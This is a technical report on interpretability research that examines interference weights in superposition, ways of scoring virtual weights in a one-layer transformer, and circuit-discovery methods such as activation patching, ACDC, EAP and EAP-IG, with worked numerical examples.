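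Because language models have far more features than dimensions and developers usually train them with weight decay, their related features probably overlap more than random vectors would. This makes some weak connections helpful, and an unexpectedly strong overlap could reflect either a real association or an accident.

### A toy model with a known answer

To separate real connections from accidental ones, researchers need a case where they know which connections should exist. Olah, Turner and Conerly used a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them:

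x' = ReLU(Ux + b), where U = WᵀW

x holds the 100 feature values, W compresses them into 20 dimensions, and b is a set of adjustable thresholds. Each feature is active 2% of the time. U contains the 10,000 virtual weights. A perfect solution would connect each feature to itself with a weight of 1 and to the other 99 with weights of zero, but the network can't do this with only 20 dimensions.

They give two definitions of interference weights. The first compares the observed weights with the ideal weights, which the model would have if its features did not need to share dimensions:

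U = U_ideal + U_interference

The second definition uses the change in loss, ΔL(U_ij), from setting one virtual weight to zero. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference. Turner, Wu and Batson use this definition and call ΔL helpfulness.

The definitions can disagree. If a weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 0.5, the first definition splits it into a real part of 0.5 and interference of 0.3. Under the second, the whole weight is real if removing it raises the loss. The definitions disagree completely about the connection between "December" and "Christmas". A network with enough room would copy each word separately, so the whole connection is interference under the first definition. Under the second it is real, because it improves the reconstruction. The second definition seems more useful for finding influential pathways, since it concerns the existing network rather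 than a hypothetical larger one.

Olah, Turner and Conerly also retrained the model with a different random seed, which changed the starting weights and the order of the data. When they plotted each virtual weight in one model against the same weight in the other, the real weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights were unrelated. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, but the interference weights still did not. This suggests that researchers can test connections without knowing the right answer by training a model twice and distrusting any connection that appears in only one of the two versions.

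The test works less well when features are correlated, because the data then influence which features overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 pairs of small classifiers for each of three kinds of data. The arrangement of features varied widely between seeds when inputs were independent, but was nearly identical when neighbouring classes in a cycle tended to be active together.

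They also trained image classifiers with different seeds and compared the overlaps between the vectors for different classes. The correlation between seeds was at least 0.80 in every setting and reached 0.99 in some. Some of these overlaps may be useful, since cats resemble dogs, but agreement between seeds can't distinguish the useful ones from interference. A connection that differs between seeds is still likely to be interference.

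### When real and accidental weights are the same size

In the first toy model, real weights are too easy to tell apart from interference weights. The real ones are mostly larger, so a cutoff on size would separate them. But in an earlier study of a one-layer language model, the researchers found a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) whose real and interference weights overlapped in size.

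They therefore designed a harder task, in which the network has to approximate

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here A is a random matrix of real connections and v is a constant vector of −0.1. The network compresses 128 features into 16 dimensions, using separate matrices to compress and expand them. The features form 8 blocks of 16, and A connects about 10% of the pairs within each block, so about 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights are real connections. In the trained network, the real and interference weights overlapped strongly in size.

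When real connections are this rare, even a good cutoff selects many false ones. For example, a cutoff that kept all 205 real weights and only 2% of the interference weights would still keep about 324 interference weights, so most of the selected connections would be false.

This result shows that overlap can happen but not how common it is, because the researchers searched for a setting that produced it. They wanted the overlap to last until training converged, but with the block structure it did not.

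### Cheap tests for interference

Both definitions are impractical for large models. With 10 million features, there are 100 trillion possible connections. The first definition requires storing and training weights for all of them, and the second requires measuring the loss with each one removed.

Olah, Turner and Conerly therefore tried four scores that take less computation on the toy model. The first is the size of the virtual weight. The second, expected attribution, is the weight's average effect on its target, so a large weight from a feature that is almost never active scores low. The third counts effects more when the target is strongly active. The fourth is how often the weight has any effect. They compared each score with how much removing the weight changed the loss, and counted a weight as real if the loss rose by more than 0.0001.

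They first measured what share of the real weights each score found and how many false ones it included. The results looked much more promising when they replaced the share of real weights with the total loss contribution of the weights found. Missing a real weight with a tiny effect matters little by this measure, as it would to someone looking for the main pathways. However, the total adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so, like Optimal Brain Damage, it ignores interactions between weights.

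The paper describes the work as very preliminary, to be treated like experiments a colleague might share at a lab meeting. It suggests checking the low-compute scores in real models by measuring how a small sample of weights affects the loss.

They also doubt that a stored weight always divides into separate contributions. Suppose two features share one dimension, one as +1 and the other as −1, and the network needs to double both. A single weight of 2 does this. Half of the weight can't be assigned to each feature, because the weight would still be 2 if the network had only one of them. Methods from compressed sensing, which recover sparse signals from relatively few measurements, assume that contributions add, so they may not recover the real connections.

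### Whether interference can be ignored

If interference weights are noise, ignoring them would make a network much easier to understand. Olah, Turner and Conerly think this is probably acceptable for alignment research, or at least that interference weights matter much less there than real weights. They aren't fully convinced, and they suggest that the answer may determine whether researchers can describe a network's mechanisms globally, instead of one prompt at a time with attribution graphs.

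But the network computes with every weight, whatever its origin. Turner, Wu and Batson write that large virtual weights reflect "a real part of the model's forward pass" even when they are unhelpful. Ordinary data rarely activate features in combinations that make the interference add up, but someone could choose an input that does. This may be one cause of adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model fail.

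In the toy model, the virtual weights into one output would ideally be (1, 0, 0, …). Changing the input by a vector of length δ could then change that output by at most δ. With superposition, the virtual weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, …). The most damaging change is proportional to this weight vector and, if we ignore the threshold, shifts the output by δ times the vector's length. The average squared length is at least k/m, which is 5 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, so the attack is about √5 = 2.2 times as effective and the squared error is 5 times as large. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension, as this calculation predicts.

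Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition could be the main cause of adversarial examples. In toy models of the same size, training on adversarial examples increased robustness and reduced superposition. In the models they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as strong without this training. In the last stage of the image classifier ResNet18, a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as a normal image did, but a simpler attack barely changed the number.

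Their evidence from ResNet18 is weaker because they couldn't measure superposition directly. They used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders as a substitute and found that robust models' activations were easier to reconstruct. That fits their explanation, but activations that vary along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct. They also couldn't change superposition in ResNet18 to test whether robustness changed with it.

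Stevinson and colleagues make the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. In their synthetic task, all 1,000 attacks failed when the network had a dimension for every class. For image classifiers, they used the overlaps between class vectors to predict how attacks would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 with ten classes in two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions, even though all of these attacks succeeded. Interference between the class vectors therefore explains very little about the attacks in ten dimensions, though interference in earlier layers might explain some of them.

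Whether it is safe to ignore interference therefore depends on which inputs matter. An explanation of how a model usually completes a sentence can leave out a connection between two features that never occur together in ordinary text. Someone trying to show that no input can trigger a dangerous behaviour has to account for that connection, because an attacker could look for an input that activates both features.

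## Large weights and influential weights in a small language model

Toy models show that interference weights can exist, but researchers design those models to produce them. Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text. They made the transformer small enough that they could estimate how much each virtual weight affects the output and, for a sample of weights, measure whether that effect helps or harms.

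### One layer and 331 million virtual weights

The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 hidden units in its feed-forward part. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions, its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and it can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Turner, Wu and Batson trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, using each token once. Its loss on held-out text is 3.38 nats per token. Guessing uniformly among tokens would give a loss of ln 4,096 = 8.32, so the weights together reduce the loss by 4.94 nats.

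Because a hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to stand in for the feed-forward part. The transcoder doesn't reproduce the output perfectly, so they add the missing part back at each token to make the expanded model's predictions match the original's. They don't score the missing part, and the analysis therefore leaves out any mechanism in it.

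Every connection in the expanded model starts from a token, a position in the text or a feature. Most end at a feature or at a logit, the model's score for a possible next token. The rest determine how strongly one token attends to another. The table lists the six families of connections. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions.

| Family | Calculation | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
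| Inputs to logits, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to logits, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs to attention scores | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

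The total is about 331 million, or more than 100 virtual weights for each of the model's 2.9 million parameters.

### Calculating effectiveness

Effectiveness estimates how far the model's output distribution moves when one virtual weight is removed. The exact distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is also in nats. Turner, Wu and Batson use an approximation that is accurate for small changes:

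effectiveness = ½·E[Var_p(a)]

Here a is the vector of amounts that the weight adds to the logits. The variance is across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability p, and E is the average over the text. If the weight added the same amount to every logit, the probabilities would not change and the variance would be zero.

A weight w into a single logit adds sw to that logit and nothing to the others, where s is the activation of the source. A quantity that equals sw with probability p and zero otherwise has variance s²w²p(1 − p). The formula becomes

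effectiveness = ½·w²·E[s²·p(1 − p)]

where p is now the probability of the target token. A large weight therefore has little effect if its source is rarely active or if the model is already almost certain that the target will, or won't, come next.

In an invented example, a source has an activation of 1 on one token in 1,000 and is otherwise inactive. It has a weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 and a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.2. The first weight's effectiveness is ½ × 16 × 0.001 × 0.0001, or 8 × 10⁻⁷. The second's is ½ × 1 × 0.001 × 0.16, or 8 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the smaller weight 100 times as effective. The exact KL divergences are about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 6.5 × 10⁻⁵. The approximation therefore overstates the large weight's effect, and the true ratio is over 200.

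The average in the formula doesn't contain w, so a single pass over the text is enough to compute it for every pair of source and target. Turner, Wu and Batson used about 537 million tokens.

Weights into features need a different calculation because a feature has a threshold. Suppose a feature outputs its total input if that exceeds 1 and zero otherwise. The current token contributes −4 through one weight and everything else contributes 3, so the total is −1 and the feature is off. Removing that weight would raise the total to 3 and switch the feature on, but a calculation that counts only active features would miss this effect. The researchers therefore recalculate the feature's activation without the weight, then estimate how much that change would alter the output distribution.

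### Calculating helpfulness

A weight can change the predictions a lot and make them worse. Helpfulness measures this directly, as the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. For a weight into a logit, the rise on one token is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw if the target is the correct next token

and just the logarithm if it isn't. For a positive weight the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight leaves more probability for other tokens. The sw is the cost of lowering the correct token's score.

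For the weight of 1 in the example, the logarithm is −0.135. Removing the weight lowers the loss by 0.135 when the target is wrong and raises it by 0.865 when the target is right. The weight helps if the target is correct more than 13.5% of the time when the source is active. If the target never follows the source, any positive weight between them is harmful.

The formula also suggests why harmful weights exist. As a function of one weight into a logit, the loss has a single valley. If training could adjust that weight separately until it reached the bottom, removing the weight could never lower the loss. A harmful weight into a logit therefore means that training either couldn't adjust the weight separately, as superposition implies, or stopped too early. The loss was still falling when training ended, so unfinished training could explain some of the harmful weights.

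Weights that don't end at a logit have no such simple formula, and measuring their helpfulness takes much more computation. A single weight also usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so the sign of its average effect is hard to determine. Turner, Wu and Batson used about one billion tokens to measure the helpfulness of random samples of weights.

### The prediction after "IN"

One paper title in the training text, printed in capitals, contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE. At the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E" next. Three paths contribute to this prediction, but none scores "E" highest. The direct path from the current token and its position scores "Mrs" highest, attention scores "ely" highest, and the feed-forward part scores "ATION" highest, which would spell ACETYLCHOLINATION. "E" has the highest combined score because all three paths score it fairly high, so following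 only the strongest contribution on each path would miss the correct answer.

The weights from "IN" alone show a similar pattern. The largest points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight is harmful whenever it has any effect. Training acts directly on this weight only to reduce it, so its size must come from adjustments made for other tokens or from the random starting weights. It is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because the other paths usually keep the probability of "utions" very low.

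When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead, "T" came first and "E" second. Both are plausible continuations in capitals, and "T" follows "IN" more often. The top weights were in largely the same order when sorted by helpfulness.

The virtual weights from "IN" are approximately normally distributed, while their effectiveness is roughly lognormal and spans ten orders of magnitude. Despite this range, there is no gap between effective and ineffective weights, and so no natural cutoff.

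### When size is a good guide and when it isn't

Large virtual weights are sometimes the useful ones. For example, one feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights point to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are very helpful, and sorting the feature's weights by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the top of the list. The largest negative weights also make sense, since they lower the scores of word pieces in the Latin alphabet.

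Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, yet its largest weights point to tokens in Arabic script. Those weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but effectiveness alone can't separate helpful weights from harmful ones, and both remain among the more effective connections.

A third feature shows how ranking weights by size can produce a wrong explanation. It is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which wrongly suggests that it activates at particular positions. Positions also affect the feature through attention, and this contribution nearly cancels the direct one. Across 271 passages, each rise of 1 in either contribution went with a fall of about 0.99 in the other. Their sum was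 nearly constant and never exceeded about 30% of the input that the feature needs to activate.

The most effective weights are those from the line break and other whitespace tokens. The line break has a small positive weight, while the other whitespace tokens have the largest negative ones. All of these tokens receive similar input through attention when the surrounding text is code. Because of their negative weights, the other whitespace tokens need more of this input to activate the feature, so only line breaks activate it strongly. The pathway combines a general signal that the text is code with inhibitory connections that block the signal at the other whitespace tokens. A search for the strongest excitatory connections would have missed the inhibitory ones.

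To see whether these cases were typical, Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families, choosing extra weights from among the most and least effective. The least effective weights had almost no helpfulness, as expected. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Sorting by the size of the virtual weight gave a smaller gap, and in some families no gap.

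### Pruning the virtual weights

The researchers then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text they hadn't used to calculate effectiveness. Even the smallest version in the table has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters (2.9 million).

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
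|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The increase of 0.07 is small compared with the 4.94 nats that the full model saves. But each of the 282 million weights removed at 85% sparsity had an effectiveness below 10⁻⁹ nats, so the effect of removing one is negligible but becomes measurable when all of them are removed. With 99% removed, the number of remaining weights is close to the original parameter count, and performance is much worse.

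Pruning by effectiveness did better than pruning by size at every sparsity, and also within each family except the negative weights from features to logits. This agrees with the experiments on stored weights, where scores that account for the data usually do better than size alone. Effectiveness derives from the saliency used in Optimal Brain Damage, because at a minimum of the loss the average curvature equals the quantity that effectiveness uses. However, the sparsity levels aren't comparable with those for stored weights, because virtual weights are products of shared matrices and no change to a single stored parameter would remove just one of them.

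### Why the model is still dense

To estimate how many connections a complete description would need, Turner, Wu and Batson measured the helpfulness of another 7,765 randomly chosen weights. On average, 47.6% of them were helpful, about 13% had no effect, and the rest were harmful. Many of the measured effects were so close to zero that their sign was uncertain. But the weights that were helpful beyond statistical doubt still made up tens of percent of the sample, which would mean tens of millions of helpful connections in the full model.

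Most of those connections contribute very little. An estimated 2.43% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. These totals sum the effects of removing each helpful weight individually. Harmful weights were nearly as common in the sample as helpful ones, but their total effect was 13 times smaller.

The two percentages mean that, among the helpful weights alone, the top 5.1% hold 90% of the helpfulness and the top 29% hold 99%. In the lognormal formula from the start of the report, both points give a σ of about 2.9. If the distribution is lognormal, the top 1% of helpful weights would hold about 70%. This is only a rough estimate, because two points can't show that the distribution is lognormal and the top 2.43% of the sample is fewer than 200 weights. Still, helpfulness is distributed far more unequally than the nearly normal virtual weights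 from "IN".

The model can still be called dense even though 2.43% of its weights hold 90% of the helpfulness. That share of 331 million weights is about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping 99% of the helpfulness would take 45 million. Turner, Wu and Batson acknowledge that it is hard to say which level matters. For someone who wants only the main pathways, 90% seems more relevant, and 8 million connections could still be an improvement if each one were easy to interpret. But finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even in this model.

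The researchers suspect that no other way of scoring connections would make the model much sparser, and that the problem is using tokens and features as the units. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that end words raises the score of each of 1,000 tokens that begin words. Describing this rule token by token takes a million connections, all of them helpful. Adding an intermediate unit for "a new word starts here" reduces the number to 2,000, but this shorter description can't be found by ranking the million connections.

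This argument is convincing for individual scores, but choosing weights together might still do better. Two connections that each seem helpful may be interchangeable, so a pruned model needs only one. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, use gradient descent to learn a single ranking of components, trained so that keeping only the top of the ranking works well at many cutoffs. When they wrote the paper, the method led a public benchmark for finding the components behind particular behaviours. It is an open question whether a ranking learned this way would need fewer of the one-layer model's virtual weights.

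### Cheaper scores for larger models

Researchers want context-independent weights because tests on single inputs can't show what else would activate a feature. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky and colleagues (2024) give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence may show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature. Their transcoders separate each connection into a fixed part (the virtual weight) and a part that depends on the input.

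The fixed part includes interference, and a large model has too many connections to measure how helpful each one is. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Those features form hundreds of trillions of possible pairs. They also studied a smaller research model with 18 layers.

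They reduced the influence of interference by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. The simpler version, which Dunefsky and colleagues had also used, is expected residual attribution (ERA). For a virtual weight V from feature i to feature j, with activations aᵢ and aⱼ,

ERA = V × E[aᵢ, counted only when aⱼ > 0]

This is the average amount that i contributes directly to j, counting contributions only on tokens where j is active. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues introduced a target-weighted variant, TWERA, which counts tokens in proportion to how active the target is:

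TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] ÷ E[aⱼ]

The table compares three connections from an invented feature that has an activation of 2 on 1% of tokens.

| Target feature | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active with the source | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation of 4 with the source on 0.5% of tokens, and of 1 without it on another 2% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Active on one token in 100,000, always with the source | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.1 |

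Both scores remove the largest weight. They differ on the last one because ERA averages over all tokens, which makes any connection to a rare feature look unimportant. TWERA corrects for this by dividing by the target's average activation, so it is better for finding what activates a rare feature, while ERA is better for finding which connections are used often.

In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that prompts the model to name a game. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. Sorting by TWERA removed many of these connections and kept sensible ones, such as one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee. The researchers judged the connections in this one example by whether they made sense, not by measuring their effect on the model.

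TWERA also gives high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights because their features are often active together, so the ranking may reflect the activation statistics more than the weights. Both ERA and TWERA miss inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and the connection scores zero. These scores therefore tend to underrate connections like the inhibitory weights that explained the line-break feature. They also leave out signals that travel through attention, and neither measures whether a contribution to a feature then changes the model's output.

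Despite these differences, Turner, Wu and Batson found that a version of expected attribution modified to handle inhibition was quite similar to effectiveness in their one-layer model. They regard effectiveness as an improvement but expect more progress from better units than from a better score.

### Evidence from larger models

The results from the one-layer model best support the claim that a large harmful connection can occur in a transformer trained on ordinary text. For "utions", this evidence doesn't depend on the transcoder, because both ends of the connection are tokens. The percentages are much less certain to generalise, because they come from one model and one transcoder, and some of the transcoder's features still respond to unrelated things. The model also has no normalisation, and with only one layer it has no long chains of features in which an early error could grow or be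 corrected.

The 18-layer model shows signs of the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features and checked which of their connections joined features that were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share joined features that were never active together. Those connections had no effect on this text. They may matter on rarer text that the sample missed, so the researchers call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. Turner, Wu and Batson attribute this finding to Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the appendix they cite reports it for the 18-layer model.

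The evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku itself is more encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the features instead of rescoring the connections. They gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the unadjusted virtual weights among those features made sense. Features for the numbers being added connected to "lookup" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. That feature raised the scores of answers ending in 5.

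Interventions supported part of this account. On 36 + 59, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed only the last digit of the model's answer, from 95 to 98. These experiments tested the pathway for one prompt, not the whole set of global weights, and they didn't test ERA or TWERA, which the researchers didn't need for addition. Restricting the features works well for arithmetic because the researchers could list every problem. This is harder for a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, although Ameisen and colleagues report that global weights were informative there too. In the companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the features for harmful requests received input from features for specific kinds of harm.

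Other work relies on the weights more directly. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) reads circuits for visual concepts from transcoder weights without rescoring them on data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that many of the strongest connections between features in language models are meaningful. For example, two of the strong incoming connections to a feature for the word "all" also appeared in a graph of the model's computation on a particular prompt.

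These findings don't contradict the one-layer study, which also found features whose largest weights were useful. A list of the strongest connections can contain many good ones and still include some that never affect ordinary text. Nobody has measured the proportion of each in a large model. A connection that appears in the graph for one prompt was in use there, but a connection missing from that graph may be interference or may be used in another context.

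## Scoring the pathways behind one behaviour

To explain a single behaviour, researchers can score connections only on prompts where it occurs, since they don't need a list that holds for all text. This excludes any interference weight that those prompts never activate. They can also experiment on the running model instead of multiplying its matrices.

Most of this work uses coarser units than features. The nodes of the graph are attention heads, feed-forward blocks, the token embeddings and the output scores. An edge joins a node to any later node that receives its output through the residual stream. GPT-2 small, the 12-layer model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. Each head takes input separately for its queries, keys and values, so an earlier node can have three edges to the same head.

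### Swapping the signal on one edge

Activation patching tests an edge by replacing its signal with the one it would carry under a slightly different prompt. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) pair, for example, "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with the altered prompt "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Their metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the original subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. Over many such pairs, GPT-2 small averages 0.16 on the original prompts and −0.16 on the altered ones.

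To patch the edge from node u to node v, a researcher runs the altered prompt and saves u's output. The researcher then runs the original prompt but gives v the saved output, while every other node receives u's ordinary output. The change in v passes through the later layers, and the resulting change in the metric is the edge's effect.

The same operation tests a whole circuit, by patching every edge outside it at once. Faithfulness is then

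(circuit's metric − altered metric) ÷ (full model's metric − altered metric)

A verb-agreement circuit that reaches 0.08 has a faithfulness of (0.08 + 0.16) ÷ 0.32 = 0.75.

ACDC ("automated circuit discovery"), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns activation patching into a search. It starts at the output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays patched for the rest of the search. Otherwise ACDC restores it. Each test therefore runs with many other edges already patched, so the result can depend on the order of the tests. The search also needs roughly one model run per edge, which is too slow for large models.

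### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate runs with a linear estimate:

effect ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the original and altered prompts, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input on the original prompt. Estimating the effects of every edge in the model takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass.

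Suppose u's output is (2, 0) on the original prompt and (0.5, 1) on the altered one, and the gradient at v is (0.4, −0.2). The output changes by (−1.5, 1), so the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.2 = −0.8. Another node that reads the same output might have a gradient of (0, 0.1), which gives an estimated effect of +0.1, so the same output can support a behaviour through one edge and work against it through another.

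Unlike Optimal Brain Damage, EAP uses the slope and ignores the curvature, so it needs a metric that isn't at its minimum before patching. For example, the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so its gradient is zero and every edge would score zero.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested EAP on three tasks for which other researchers had found circuits by hand. In one task, indirect object identification (IOI), a typical prompt describes Mary and John going to a shop and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model must answer "Mary". Syed and colleagues treated the circuits found by hand as correct and measured how well each method separated edges in the circuit from edges outside it. EAP did best on two tasks and ACDC on the third. On IOI, only six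 edges outside the circuit had EAP scores above 0.25 or below −0.25.

EAP did surprisingly well given how poorly it approximated the true patching effects. In the small model that completes Python documentation, its scores explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and were about twice as large. Agreement with hand-found circuits is also an imperfect test, since they may contain mistakes. Running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone, which suggests using EAP's estimates to narrow the search and experiments to finish it.

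### When the local gradient is misleading

The linear estimate fails badly when a later component is saturated. Suppose a signal x affects the metric through min(x, 1), and patching lowers x from 3 to 0. The metric falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. Using the gradient at x = 0 instead would give a fall of 3, three times the true change.

Hanna and colleagues address this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient along a straight path between the two prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, computes

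effect ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (average of ∇ᵥM at m points along the path)

With m = 5, the points in the example are x = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is 1 at the lowest point and zero at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated fall is 0.6. With more points, the estimate approaches the correct value of 1. Hanna and colleagues found that five points were enough in practice. The method also works with KL divergence, because the gradient is generally not zero partway along the path.

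EAP and EAP-IG were compared on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful by about 0.1 at small sizes on predicting a later year, and by at least 0.2 at every size on matching capitals to countries. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward block too low, and the task needs that edge. On IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 with the task's usual metric, while circuits based on exact patching passed 0.8.

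EAP-IG's scores for individual edges had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on every task, always higher than EAP's, but EAP ranked the full set of edges more accurately. Both results are possible because a few edges have much larger effects than the rest. Those few edges dominate an ordinary correlation, while a comparison of ranks depends mostly on the thousands of edges with negligible effects. EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

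Another remedy is to restore the curvature term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add ½δᵀHδ to the estimate, where δ is the change in activation and H holds the second derivatives of the metric. They tested this on attention heads and feed-forward units rather than edges. Without the correction, the average error for the five most important components ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects, depending on the model and task. For GPT-2 on IOI, the correction reduced the error from 18% to 12%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3%.

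One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the linear estimate, so a short list based on the estimate could easily have left it out. The correction can also increase the error when the activation changes a lot. For Pythia-410M on IOI, a single correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, and five steps brought it down to 18%.

### Edges that matter only together

Even the exact effect of patching one edge can mislead. Suppose edges A and B both carry a signal of 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and a later node computes min(a + b, 1). The node acts as an OR gate, since either signal is enough. Its output on the original prompt is min(2, 1) = 1. Patching A gives min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, and patching B gives the same, so each edge scores zero. Patching both gives 0, so the output depends on the pair, but a ranking of individual effects would leave out both edges.

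The table compares this node with an AND gate and a simple average. "Restore A" means running the altered prompt but giving A its original signal. The last column shows A's score when the gradient is averaged along a path on which both signals grow together, as they can in EAP-IG.

| Later node | Fall when A is patched | Fall when both are patched | Rise when A is restored | Path-averaged score for A |
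|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(a + b, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND: max(a + b − 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average: (a + b) ÷ 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

EAP would also give zero for both edges of the OR gate, because the node is saturated. EAP-IG divides the credit between them because it interpolates between whole prompts, so both signals fall together and the node leaves its flat region. This may help explain why EAP-IG finds good circuits despite its mediocre accuracy on single edges. For the AND gate, patching either edge alone removes the whole output, so adding the two effects would count that output twice.

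ACDC would find only one edge of the OR gate. If it patches A first, the output doesn't change, so A stays patched. Patching B then removes the output, so B stays in the circuit. Testing in the opposite order would keep A instead. Either circuit is perfectly faithful but incomplete. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in general, the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness needs only one edge from each OR gate. If someone disabled that circuit, the behaviour would continue through the other path.

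*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that restoring signals finds both inputs to an OR gate but neither input to an AND gate, while patching does the opposite. Doing both covers these two cases but still fails when a node needs any two of three signals. Patching one signal leaves the two that the node needs, and restoring one provides too few, so all three edges score zero in both tests. Testing every pair of edges would find them, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs.

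### Components that compensate

In an OR gate, both paths are already active. In other cases, a later component changes what it does because an earlier one is missing. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) lists several known forms of this self-repair. Backup heads take over when another head is removed. Some feed-forward units normally erase part of a component's output, so they have less to erase when that component is removed. Removing a component also shortens the vector, so normalisation amplifies the outputs of the others.

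Edin and colleagues describe another form, which occurs inside a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention 0.5, 0.5 and 0 among three tokens that supply the values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. Removing the attention score for the first token moves its share to the second, which supplies the same value, so the output stays at 1. Removing the scores for both the first and second tokens moves all the attention to the third, and the output falls to 0.

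The gradient has the same blind spot. If sⱼ is the share of attention on token j and gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to that share, the slope with respect to the underlying score is

sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When the tokens with large shares supply similar information, their g values are nearly equal and the sum is close to zero. Edin and colleagues found an average of 65 to 1,200 such cases per input, depending on the model and dataset.

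Gradients can also overestimate the effect of an interaction. If a signal of 3 reaches a query with weight 4 and a key with weight 5, the query is 12, the key is 15, and their product is 180. Replacing the signal with zero lowers the product by 180. The gradient-based estimate of this drop is 3 × (4 × 15 + 5 × 12) = 360, because it counts the change once through the query and again through the key.

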